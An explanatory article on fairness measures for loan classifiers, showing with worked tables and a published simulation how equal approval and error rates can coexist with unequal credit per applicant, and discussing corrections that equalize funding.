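# How a lender can approve groups at equal rates, with equal error rates, and still lend them unequal sums

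## What approval rates and error rates measure in lending

Group fairness measures are statistics that compare how a decision rule treats different groups, such as women and men or different ethnic groups. In lending, the rule may be a classifier, a program that sorts loan applications into approvals and denials. The usual measures compare how often the lender approves each group's applicants and how often it makes mistakes about them. Both are calculated from numbers of applicants, not loan amounts, so a lender can have equal approval and error rates for two groups and still give one of them far less credit.

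Auditors still rely on these counts. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested models in eight settings and measured each model's gaps in positive decisions and in error rates. Two of the settings were in lending: consumer loans from Lending Club and farm loans under a United States Small Business Administration programme. Researchers commonly treat a gap in positive decisions below 0.1 as acceptable, but this convention has no legal force.

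### From application to decision

A loan classifier starts from features, the facts a lender holds about an applicant, such as income and past late payments. A statistical model turns the features into a score. The ideal score is the share of people with exactly these features who repay, according to the *Classification* chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and machine learning*. The lender sets a threshold, approves applicants who score above it and denies the rest.

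The right approval threshold depends on what mistakes cost the lender. The *Classification* chapter supposes, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to someone with repayment probability r is then profitable on average when r > 6 × (1 − r), or when r exceeds 6/7 (about 86 percent). If the interest and the possible loss are both proportional to the amount lent, that amount cancels out, and the lender can decide whether to approve the loan without considering its size.

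Papers in this field differ on which outcome they call "positive" and which "negative". Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, codes default as 1, so a false positive is a good customer whom the model marks as a bad risk. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, treat repayment as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

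### The measures, read off one table

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups and knows whether each applicant would repay a loan, including the applicants it denied.

| Group and decision | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Group A, denied | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Group B, approved | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Group B, denied | 6 | 28 | 34 |

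The variable G is the applicant's group. The decision D is 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if it denies them, and the outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. (Most papers use A for the group and Ŷ for the decision.) The share of group A that the lender approves is P(D = 1 | G = A).

A group's base rate, p = P(Y = 1 | G), is the share of its applicants who would repay if given the loan. It is 80 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B.

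Approval parity holds when every group has the same approval rate (approvals divided by applicants): P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). Computer scientists call this demographic parity or statistical parity. The invented lender fails it because it approves 78 percent of one group and 66 percent of the other. Some auditors report the difference between the two rates and others report the ratio, which is called the adverse impact ratio in United States fair-lending practice.

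Error rates compare the lender's decisions with whether applicants would repay. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who are approved, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G). It is 72 of 80 in group A and 54 of 60 in group B, or 90 percent in both. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who are approved, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G). It is 6 of 20 in group A and 12 of 40 in group B, or 30 percent in both. Equalized odds holds when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so this lender satisfies it. Because the lender approves 90 percent of repayers in each group, it wrongly denies the other 10 percent.

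Predictive parity holds when approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, that is, when P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) does not depend on G. In group A 72 of 78 borrowers repay, about 92 percent, and in group B 54 of 66, about 82 percent, so the lender does not meet this standard. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) associates approval parity and equalized odds with the point of view of the person being assessed, and predictive parity with that of the decision maker, who wants approvals to be equally reliable in every group.

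No real lender can fill in the whole table. Defaults come to light months or years after the decision, and often only among the applicants the lender accepted, according to *Introduction and Historical Development*, the opening chapter of an online book on credit scoring. A lender can calculate approval rates from its decisions alone and check predictive parity using only the approved loans. True and false positive rates also require the outcomes of denied applicants, which someone has to estimate. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, a later chapter of the same book, reports that the public register of United States mortgage applications contains no default outcomes, so outsiders know even less than lenders.

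### Where the measures came from

Researchers in educational testing worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Einhorn and Bass considered a version of predictive parity for employment tests in 1971. Credit was among the early examples in computer science. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) began *Fairness Through Awareness* with a credit card company that used data from a tracking network to choose which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. They were concerned about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities toward worse credit offers, so the question from the beginning included what kind of credit people get as well as whether they get any.

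Dwork and colleagues formally defined statistical parity and argued that it was not enough. One of their examples is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a decision maker deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discrimination later. A bank could do this by approving the same share of each group but choosing the strongest applicants from group A and the weakest from group B. The resulting defaults would give the bank a reason to refuse group B in future.

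Hardt and colleagues repeated this objection and added that approval parity can rule out even a perfect prediction. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 applicants from group A in the table and 60 from group B. To approve 70 from each, it would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not. Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which always permits the perfect prediction. They also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true positive rate, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group.

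### When the measures conflict

The invented lender satisfies equalized odds and fails the other two measures, and no adjustment of its threshold will bring all three into line. The reason is arithmetic. A group's approval rate is

p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate).

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their approval rates must differ. The only exception is a lender whose true and false positive rates are equal. Such a lender approves future defaulters and future repayers at the same rate, so its score doesn't help it tell them apart.

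Equalized odds and predictive parity collide in a similar way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties them together. With v for the share of approved applicants who repay, it reads

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (true positive rate).

In group A this gives 4 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 0.3, as the table shows. If the lender wanted group B's borrowers to repay as reliably as group A's while still approving 90 percent of group B's repayers, the equation would give a false positive rate of 1.5 × 1/12 × 0.9, or about 0.11. The lender would have to approve four or five of group B's 40 would-be defaulters instead of the current 12, and the two groups' false positive rates would no longer match.

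Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that its high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates.

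Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, before a lender applies a threshold. In lending terms, their three conditions are that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of repayment in each group, that repayers have the same average score in each group, and that defaulters do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at equal rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if the data are close to one of those two cases.

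Approval parity and predictive parity are easier to combine, at least when predictive parity is defined narrowly to cover only approved applicants. The lender could approve 60 people in each group, and 54 of each 60 would repay. But 26 of the 40 people it denied in group A would also have repaid, compared with 6 of the 40 in group B, so repayment rates would differ among the denied applicants instead.

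The conflict also appears in actual credit scores. The *Classification* chapter uses Federal Reserve data from 2003 on the scores and later payment records of about 174,000 people in four racial and ethnic groups. With thresholds set to give every group the same approval rate, the false positive rate for Black applicants was more than three times that for Asian applicants. With thresholds chosen for profit alone, the true positive rate for Asian applicants was twice that for Black applicants. People disagree about which measure should give way. Critics of equalized odds point out that enforcing it can make predictions worse for some groups than they need to be. One reply is that unequal error rates show whom the lender's mistakes harm, and that reporting them gives the lender a reason to collect better data.

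When base rates are equal, a lender can meet all the measures at once, though it can still fail every one, for instance by making more mistakes about one group. If 80 of group B's 100 applicants would repay, as in group A, then equal error rates produce equal approval rates and equal repayment rates among borrowers. Conversely, if a lender with a useful score meets both approval parity and equalized odds, the groups must have equal base rates, and the lender then meets predictive parity as well.

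This conflict is the better-known problem with fairness measures, and a gap in loan sums is a separate one. The gap can arise even when the measures all agree and the lender passes every test, for example when two groups differ only in how much they ask for, so choosing a different measure from the list would not reveal it.

### What a yes or no leaves out

An applicant asks for a requested amount, and the lender provides a granted amount, which is zero after a denial and may be less than the request after an approval. Neither amount appears in any of the formulas above. A shopkeeper who asks for $20,000 counts as one approval whether the lender grants $5,000 or the full sum. If the invented lender halved every loan to group B, the counts in the table would not change.

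Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and decision. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, the eight counts in the table describe that distribution. A loan's size can therefore alter such a measure only if it changes whom the lender approves or who repays. Hardt and colleagues were concerned with a different limitation, that these measures cannot distinguish situations that produce the same statistics for different reasons. The eight counts also omit the effort a rejected applicant would need to overturn the decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports that this effort still differed between rejected women and men under each of three parity criteria.

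The outcome column also records only a yes or no, which typically oversimplifies repayment. The *Classification* chapter notes that defaults vary in how much of the debt the lender recovers. Someone might also repay $2,000 without difficulty but default on $20,000, so even a base rate depends on the size of the loans.

The original fairness definitions do not require an auditor to reduce a loan decision to "approved" or "denied". Dwork and colleagues defined statistical parity for any set of outcomes, and Hardt and colleagues remarked that equalized odds also applies to continuous quantities. Grazioso and colleagues, who mention credit tiers as an example of non-binary decisions, extend the standard formulas to several categories. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the widely used auditing toolkit Fairlearn, gives a version of parity for numerical predictions in which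 every group has the same share of members above any given value. However, the toolkit's function for the parity difference covers only classification. An auditor who recorded the amount granted, instead of only "approved" or "denied", could use such a version to detect a gap in loan sizes.

The omission matters because people read approval parity as a statement about resources. Fairlearn says it reflects an assumption that resources should go to groups in proportion. In lending the resource is money, so the corresponding figure is credit per applicant, a group's total granted amount divided by its number of applicants. This equals the group's approval rate multiplied by the average loan among its approved applicants. Approval parity equalizes the approval rate but does not limit how much the average loans can differ.

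## Two groups that differ only in how much they ask for

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 500 applicants would repay a loan, and the lender approves 450 of them along with 50 applicants who would default. Everyone in group A asks for $10,000, everyone in group B asks for $20,000, and the lender gives each approved applicant the full amount requested. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) describes two such groups, identical except that one asks for twice as much credit on average.

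| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Requested amount per person | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Total granted amount | $5 million | $10 million |
| Credit per applicant | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of requested money granted | 50% | 50% |

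Because the base rates are equal, the usual measures do not conflict, and the lender meets approval parity, equalized odds and predictive parity exactly. Group B still receives twice as much money, but it also asked for twice as much. The lender granted each group half of what it requested, so people can reasonably dispute whether the extra $5 million is unfair.

The equal error rates also hide a difference in the size of the errors. The lender denies 50 people in each group who would have repaid, withholding $500,000 from group A and $1 million from group B. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that evaluations of predictive models generally treat individuals alike, as if denying a loan to someone who could repay did the same harm to everyone. The paper questions this even for loans of similar size, since being denied a loan for education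 will probably affect a person's life differently from being denied one for a vacation home.

### Why the gap can be any size

The usual measures depend only on the eight counts of people by group, decision and repayment, so they don't limit the gap in the amounts lent. If group B's applicants each asked for $200,000, with the same decisions and repayment, the group would receive $100 million and its rates would not change.

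The argument works for any lender that approves at least one applicant in each group. The lender can choose any two sums of money and divide one equally among group A's approved applicants and the other equally among group B's. All eight counts stay the same, so a statistic calculated from them cannot show how the lender divided the money. This applies to every measure that is oblivious in Hardt and colleagues' sense. Their definition also covers measures that use a score in place of the decision, so comparing the accuracy of the scores would not reveal the gap either.

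*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) reinterprets the standard fairness measures by assigning a value to each outcome instead of only counting it. The simplest version of the framework uses four values for what a decision is worth to the applicant: one for approved applicants who repay, one for approved applicants who default, and one each for denied applicants who would have repaid or defaulted. A group's average benefit is the sum of these values, weighted by the share of its applicants in each situation. In the example, the shares are 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent in both groups, so the averages are equal whatever the four values are. The framework also allows the values to differ between groups or individuals, which is necessary to account for one approval bringing $10,000 and another $20,000.

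*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) expresses approval parity as a welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's benefits into one number, by giving each selected person a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. With those values, each group in the example has a total of 500. If the requested amount replaces the 1, the totals become $5 million and $10 million. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) gives a reason to care about this substitution: people presumably object to group disparities because the groups benefit unequally, and judging that requires looking at how selection or rejection affects people's welfare. Dollars are only a rough guide to welfare, though, since a $20,000 loan may not be worth twice as much to its borrower as a $10,000 loan.

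An auditor who recorded the granted amounts would find the gap. But Grazioso and colleagues want auditors to calculate fairness statistics on the decision the lender actually made, and this lender only approved or denied applications. The applicants chose the amounts, so an auditor could follow this advice, record only approvals and denials, and miss the gap.

### Incomes and requests that double together

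The example assumes that neither the lender's decisions nor the applicants' repayment depends on the size of the loan. This would be hard to believe if the two groups had the same incomes. Payments on a loan twice as large would take twice as much of a borrower's income, so more of group B's applicants would default, and a careful lender would deny more of them. The counts would then differ, and the usual measures could detect the difference.

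A loan-to-income rule is a more realistic way to meet the assumption. The lender divides the requested amount by the applicant's annual income and approves the loan if the ratio is no higher than some limit. Doubling both numbers leaves the ratio unchanged. Someone who earns $40,000 and asks for $10,000 and someone who earns $80,000 and asks for $20,000 are both asking for a quarter of a year's income.

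If each applicant in group A has a counterpart in group B who earns twice as much and asks for twice as much, the rule gives both the same decision. If repayment also depends on the size of the loan relative to income, and not on the sum itself, both repay or both default, and every count in the table matches. The assumption about repayment is shakier, because food and heating do not necessarily cost a household twice as much when its income doubles. Group B's borrowers might therefore have more money to spare and repay somewhat more often.

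Regulators also use loan-to-income ratios. The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, limits mortgages of 4.5 times income or more to 15 percent of the number of new residential mortgages a lender makes each year. A £180,000 mortgage on an income of £40,000 and a £360,000 mortgage on an income of £80,000 both have a ratio of 4.5, and each counts as one loan toward the lender's limit. The regulator offered lenders a way to opt out of the rule while it was under review. In April 2026 the British regulators proposed to drop the limit for individual lenders and keep the 15 percent limit for the market as a whole, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA and FCA consult on changes to loan to income flow* (2026).

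Real borrowers sometimes come close to the pattern in the example. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* includes data on 9,195 United States mortgages from 2018. About 93 percent of both women and men never fell 90 days behind on their payments. Credit scores averaged 743 for women and 744 for men, and debt-to-income ratios averaged 36.6 and 36.1 percent. But the average loan balance was $192,509 for women and $223,060 for men, and women's reported incomes averaged about a third less. Women also borrowed a smaller share of the property's value, so the match is imperfect. The data cover only approved loans that were made, so they do not show how many women and men applied, how much they asked for, or how many the lenders turned down.

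### When both groups ask for the same average amount

A difference in requests is only one route to unequal funding. If the lender grants every approved loan in full, credit per applicant can be split in a way that separates how much the group asked for from which of its members the lender approved:

credit per applicant = approval rate × mean request + covariance of request and approval.

To derive this, write L for the requested amount. The decision D is again 1 or 0, so the granted amount is D × L. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

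E[D × L] = E[D] × E[L] + Cov(D, L),

where E means the average over all of a group's applicants. The covariance is positive if the lender tends to approve people who ask for more than average and negative if it tends to approve people who ask for less. It equals the approval rate multiplied by the difference between the mean request of approved applicants and the mean request of all applicants. In the $10,000 and $20,000 example it is zero, because everyone within a group asks for the same sum.

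Suppose two new groups have 100 applicants each. In each group, 50 people ask for $10,000 and 50 ask for $30,000, so the mean request is $20,000. Half of each group would repay, and the lender predicts perfectly who they are and approves only those 50 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans of $10,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Approved loans of $30,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Total granted amount | $1.3 million | $700,000 |
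| Approval rate × mean request | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Covariance | +$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Credit per applicant | $13,000 | $7,000 |

The lender makes no mistakes, so both groups have a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero, and better prediction cannot close the gap in the sums lent. The gap arises because most people in group A who ask for large loans would repay, while most of the reliable borrowers in group B ask for small ones. That could happen if group A's large requests came mainly from established businesses and group B's from new ones. The share of requested money granted also differs this time, at 65 percent for group A and 35 percent for group B.

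An auditor could find this gap by comparing people who asked for the same amount. Among those who asked for $30,000, the lender approved 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and for $10,000 the figures are reversed. Grazioso and colleagues call such a test conditional demographic parity. It compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some respect that the auditor considers a legitimate reason for different treatment. The test would not reveal the gap in the original example, because everyone who asks for $10,000 there belongs to group A and everyone who asks for $20,000 belongs to group B, so there is nobody to compare. Grazioso and colleagues warn that a control variable can hide a disparity in this way when it is a proxy for group membership.

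If the lender reduces some loans, the formula must also subtract from the total the average reduction per applicant, counting zero for people the lender denies. Reductions are probably common enough to matter, although published figures often combine them with denials. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that a third of the adults who applied for credit in the United States in 2025 were denied or approved for less than they requested.

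### People who never applied

Credit per applicant leaves out everyone who did not apply. To compare whole populations, multiply by the application rate, the share of a group's members who apply:

credit per member = application rate × approval rate × mean granted amount among the approved.

Dividing total credit by a group's population instead of its number of applicants can change the result. Suppose group A's 1,000 applicants, who asked for $10,000 each, came from a population of 5,000, and group B's 1,000 applicants, who asked for $20,000 each, came from a population of 10,000. Credit per applicant is still $5,000 in group A and $10,000 in group B, but credit per member is $1,000 in both. If the populations were equal, group B would receive twice as much by either calculation.

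Application rates vary between groups. FRED's *Small Business Credit Survey* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Banks, shows that 39 percent of United States small firms with employees applied for new financing in 2025. The figure was 47 percent among firms owned by American Indians or Alaska Natives, according to a separate FRED series. If approval rates and average loan sizes were the same, that difference would give Native-owned firms about a fifth more credit per firm than small firms overall. The survey does not use a random sample, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

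A group's low application rate may itself result from how lenders behave. Mitchell and colleagues note that lenders choose whom to target with offers and may discriminate when they screen people before a formal application. A fairness test that covers only applicants can miss this, and so can comparing credit per applicant.

### Why approval parity and equal funding usually conflict

Equal funding means equal credit per applicant. Write a for a group's approval rate and m for the mean granted amount among its approved applicants. Equal funding then requires

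a(A) × m(A) = a(B) × m(B).

Approval parity requires a(A) = a(B). If the lender approves anyone, dividing both sides of a(A)m(A) = a(B)m(B) by this shared approval rate leaves m(A) = m(B). Unless it denies everyone, a lender can therefore meet both standards only if its average loan is the same in both groups.

Letting approval rates differ slightly would offset only part of the difference in loan requests. If applicants in group A request $10,000 each and those in group B request $20,000, a lender could approve 54 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B and stay within the 10-percentage-point gap that researchers commonly accept. Credit per applicant would still be $5,400 in group A and $9,000 in group B.

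To equalize funding while granting loans in full, the lender would have to approve group A at twice group B's rate. It could cut group B's approvals from 500 to 250, bringing both totals to $5 million. Even if all 250 would repay, it would be approving only half of group B's repayers, compared with 90 percent of group A's. Or it could approve everyone in group A, bringing both totals to $10 million, but it would then lend another $4.5 million to people who would default. Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would not equalize funding, since approving exactly the 500 repayers in each group produces the original totals of $5 million and $10 million. Like approval parity, equal funding can therefore rule out a perfect prediction.

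The lender could also halve every loan to group B. Both groups would then have an average loan of $10,000, and the lender would satisfy both approval parity and equal funding. But group A's borrowers would get everything they asked for while group B's would get only half, and a business that needs a $20,000 machine may have little use for $10,000.

A difference in average loan size can offset a difference in approval rates. A lender that approves 78 percent of group A and 66 percent of group B fails approval parity, but it achieves equal funding if group B's average loan is about 18 percent larger. Adjusting approval rates can't always offset a difference in loan size. In the 2018 mortgage data, men's average balance was about 1.16 times women's. If a lender approved 90 percent of men and the averages stayed the same, giving both groups equal credit per applicant would require approving 104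 percent of women, which is impossible.

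## A simulated lender with a $50,000 gap in requests

The decisions in the examples so far were chosen by hand. A real lender would train a classifier on past applications and, if it worried about fairness, adjust the decisions afterward. Pichler and colleagues tested whether the usual adjustments would close a gap in loan sums, using invented applicants whose incomes and requests they controlled. They released the work in November 2025 and published it in May 2026 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics.

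### The applicants and the approval rule

The simulation has 48,842 applicants. About a third are women, as in Adult, a dataset of personal incomes that fairness researchers often use. Incomes average $50,000 a year for both sexes, with a standard deviation of $1,000. Each applicant also has a base loan amount, independent of income, that averages $500,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000. An applicant qualifies if the base amount is no more than ten times their income. Ten times income also averages $500,000, so half of each group qualifies.

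Men request their base amount, and women request theirs plus $50,000. The extra $50,000 does not count under the rule. A woman who earns $50,000 and has a base amount of $495,000 qualifies, although she requests $545,000, nearly eleven times her income. If the lender approves her, she receives the full $545,000.

The expected funding gap per applicant is the approval rate times the difference in requests, or 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000. The rule favors people with smaller requests within each group, but equally for women and men, so the gap stays the same.

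Pichler and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 20 percent of the data. They calculated the corrections on another 16 percent, the validation set, and tested on the remaining 64 percent. To keep the forest from learning the rule perfectly, they gave the applicants random ages, education levels and other features. The forest's decisions matched the rule in about 82 percent of test cases.

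The forest learns to predict whether an applicant qualifies, so a true positive is a qualified applicant whom the lender approves, and accuracy means agreement with the rule. The simulation does not include repayment or default, so a one-point drop in accuracy after a correction cannot be converted into a number of defaults.

### Turning funding into a constraint

The method starts with a benefit function, a rule that assigns each applicant a number for what the decision is worth to them. (Pichler and colleagues call it a happiness function.) For the simulated lender it is

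benefit = decision × requested amount,

with the decision again 1 or 0. A group's average benefit is then its credit per applicant. The lender picks a tolerance, ε, and requires the two groups' averages to differ by no more than that. With ε at zero, the requirement is equal funding.

The correction comes after training, so computer scientists call it post-processing. The lender keeps the forest but changes some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the applicant's group and the forest's decision. Hardt and colleagues introduced this kind of correction to achieve equalized odds. With two groups and two decisions, the lender has four probabilities to choose. A woman's chance of getting a loan is w₁ if the forest approved her and w₀ if it denied her, and m₁ and m₀ are the corresponding chances for men. A lender that keeps all the forest's decisions sets w₁ and m₁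 to 1 and w₀ and m₀ to 0.

Rounded figures show how the calculation works. Suppose the forest approves half of each group, and ignore the small difference between the average requests of the people it approves and denies. Credit per applicant is then

women: $275,000 × (w₁ + w₀)

men: $250,000 × (m₁ + m₀).

Suppose also that the forest is right about 82 percent of the people it approves and 82 percent of those it denies, in both groups. Keeping one of its decisions is right 82 percent of the time and reversing it 18 percent of the time, so the lender's overall accuracy is

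0.5 + 0.32 × [⅓ × (w₁ − w₀) + ⅔ × (m₁ − m₀)].

The fractions are the shares of women and men among the applicants. For the uncorrected forest the formula gives 0.5 + 0.32, or 82 percent.

In all three expressions, each probability is multiplied only by a constant. The lender maximizes accuracy while keeping the funding gap at most ε and each probability between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. Each experiment, including generating the data and training the forest, took under three minutes on a desktop processor.

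Pichler and colleagues prove that the problem stays linear for any benefit function. However the function depends on income, loan size or the true outcome, the lender needs only its average within each combination of group and forest decision. Those averages become the constants in the program, as the $275,000 and $250,000 do here.

Hardt and colleagues' correction needs only counts of people, while this one also needs the sums they requested. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah prove that some information of this kind is necessary. Under their assumptions about utilities, a correction that ignores what outcomes are worth to people can guarantee equal average utility only by choosing each person's outcome uniformly at random, which with two outcomes means tossing a fair coin for each applicant.

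### Older measures as benefit functions

Approval parity counts each approval as 1 and each denial as 0. If each correct decision counts as 1 and each mistake as 0 instead, a group's average is its accuracy. Equalizing that average across groups gives the measure Pichler and colleagues call overall accuracy.

Equalized odds requires more than one benefit function, and the functions' values must differ between groups. One function assigns 1/p to each approved applicant who would repay, where p is the group's base rate, and 0 to everyone else. Averaging these values over the group gives the true positive rate. The lender in the first table approved 72 repayers among group A's 100 applicants. With a base rate of 80 percent, each counts as 1.25, so the average is 0.9. In group B it approved 54 repayers, and at a base rate of 60 percent each counts as about 1.67, which also gives an average of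 0.9. A second function, which assigns 1/(1 − p) to each approved applicant who would default, gives the false positive rate.

Predictive parity is an exception to this pattern because it divides by the number of approvals. The correction changes that number, so no fixed value per applicant will produce predictive parity.

Others had already used average benefit as a constraint before Pichler and colleagues, who present their framework as new. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, required a bank to equalize the average utility of two groups. Hossain and colleagues independently proposed the same condition, calling it group equitability. In both papers, approval parity and equal opportunity are special cases. Pichler and colleagues' main additions are the linear program for arbitrary benefits and an experiment in which the benefit is money.

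Ben-Porat and colleagues had already put loan sizes into a benefit function. An approved applicant who repays gains the amount they need divided by their group's mean, and one who defaults gains nothing. For the simulated lender, with "qualifies" in place of "repays", the division cancels the $50,000 difference. The average benefit in both groups is about 0.41, the share of applicants who qualify and are approved, so there is no gap to correct under this measure. Under the other benefit function, women are $25,000 ahead on the same loans. Whether to divide by the mean request is a moral choice about what the groups should receive equally, and the linear program can use either benefit function.

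### What the corrections did to the gap

Pichler and colleagues adjusted the forest's decisions for approval parity, overall accuracy and equalized odds, using a range of tolerances, but none of these standard corrections narrowed the funding gap. Approval parity and equalized odds widened it. Constraining the gap directly reduced it and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The gap persists because of the simulation's design, in which any correction that leaves both approval rates near 50 percent also leaves a gap of about $25,000.

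The widening is weaker evidence because it is probably an accident of the sample. A forest that approved 49.5 percent of women and 50.5 percent of men would begin with a gap of $19,750. Bringing both rates to 50 percent would raise the gap to $25,000, although approval parity does not inherently favor women. Even if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, random variation in who qualifies would typically move the gap by about $3,000 in a test set of this size. In another sample, the forest might slightly favor women, and approval parity would then narrow the gap.

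The paper also gives a formula for how many validation cases the correction needs. For the standard measures, a lender needs at least 10,596 people from each group to estimate the program's constants to within 0.02 with 99 percent confidence. Pichler and colleagues write that their experiments meet this condition, but their validation set is 16 percent of 48,842 people, or only about 7,800 in total, so the guarantee does not apply. Their finding that the results on the validation and test sets were close provides better support.

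### Who pays for equal funding

The lender can close the gap by lending less to women or more to men. The figures in this table are calculated from the paper's design, for 10,000 women, 20,000 men and a forest that is right 82 percent of the time. The paper does not report them itself.

| | No correction | Refuse more women | Approve more men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 5,000 | 4,545 | 5,000 |
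| Men approved | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Credit per woman | $275,000 | $250,000 | $275,000 |
| Credit per man | $250,000 | $250,000 | $275,000 |
| Total lent | $7.75 billion | $7.5 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Accuracy | 82% | 81.0% | 79.9% |

Refusing more women lowers their approval rate from 50 percent to about 45 percent. Of the women the forest approved, 455, or one in eleven, lose their loans. About 373 of them qualified, so refusing them is a mistake, while refusing the other 82 avoids one. The lender therefore makes 291 more mistakes in 30,000 decisions, which lowers accuracy by just under one percentage point and matches the drop that Pichler and colleagues report.

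Raising men's approval rate to 55 percent reduces accuracy more than twice as much as refusing more women. Men are two thirds of the applicants, so changing their average takes more decisions. It requires 1,000 additional approvals, about 820 of them for men who do not qualify. A program that maximizes accuracy will therefore close the gap only by refusing more women. Under these assumptions, each additional refusal reduces accuracy by the same amount, and refusals remain the less damaging remedy until the gap reaches zero.

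The groups' sizes determine whether the lender makes the correction by refusing women or by approving more men. If women made up more than about 52 percent of the applicants, the lender would approve more men, because that would reduce accuracy less than refusing women, even though neither group's claims to the money had changed.

The cheaper correction reduces total lending by $250 million, and none of that money goes to men. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They argue that it harms people arbitrarily, shows a lack of equal concern for them and can rarely be justified in practice. They propose setting a minimum that every group must reach. A minimum of $275,000 per applicant would produce the results in the right-hand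 column of the table, where men receive 1,000 extra loans. These loans would help the men only if people who fail the ten-times-income rule can afford them.

A lender with a fixed budget could instead lend men the money it withheld from women. To equalize funding and keep the total at $7.75 billion, it would refuse about 303 women and approve about 333 more men, and accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. Pichler and colleagues' program doesn't include a budget, but a lender could add one as another linear constraint.

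The lender also chooses whom to refuse more crudely than it needs to, by drawing lots among all the women the forest approved. A woman far inside the limit is as likely to lose her loan as one who barely qualifies, and two identical women can get different decisions. CDEI, a British government body that worked on data ethics, notes that the randomness in Hardt and colleagues' correction can have the same effect.

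Ben-Porat and colleagues avoid most of this randomness by letting the bank use each applicant's probability of repayment. The bank can then refuse the applicants who are least profitable relative to the benefit they would receive, and it tosses a coin only in borderline cases. Changing the first few decisions near the approval threshold costs the bank little in either group, so it will often adjust both. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that when the regulator has the right benefit function, a profit-maximizing bank never makes the worse-off group worse off, and everyone in that group who would have had a loan still gets one. The advantaged group does not benefit and may end up worse off.

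That guarantee depends on identifying the worse-off group correctly. In one of their examples, all borrowers benefit equally from a loan, and an unconstrained bank approves two thirds of one group and one third of the other. It approves six in seven good borrowers in the first group and all of them in the second. A regulator who imposes equal opportunity therefore treats the second group as the advantaged one, even though it gets fewer loans. The bank's cheapest way to comply is to cut that group's approval rate further, from 33 to about 29 percent.

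The simulated lender could make the same mistake. If women ask for an extra $50,000 because they have less saved toward the same house, the larger loan doesn't get them better housing than men. A benefit function that measures dollars still classes women as the advantaged group, and one in eleven approved women loses her loan.

### The $50,000 that the rule ignores

The equal approval rates depend on judging women by a smaller sum than the one they ask for. If the lender applied the limit of ten times income to women's actual requests, about 1 in 5,000 would qualify, or three of the roughly 16,000 women in the simulation. Incomes and base amounts vary too little for many women to make up a difference of $50,000. Half the men would still qualify. Approval parity would reveal a difference of 50 percentage points, and the funding gap would run the other way, at about $250,000 per man and $100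 per woman. (Equalized odds would reveal nothing if the lender followed the rule perfectly, since it would approve everyone who qualified and nobody else.)

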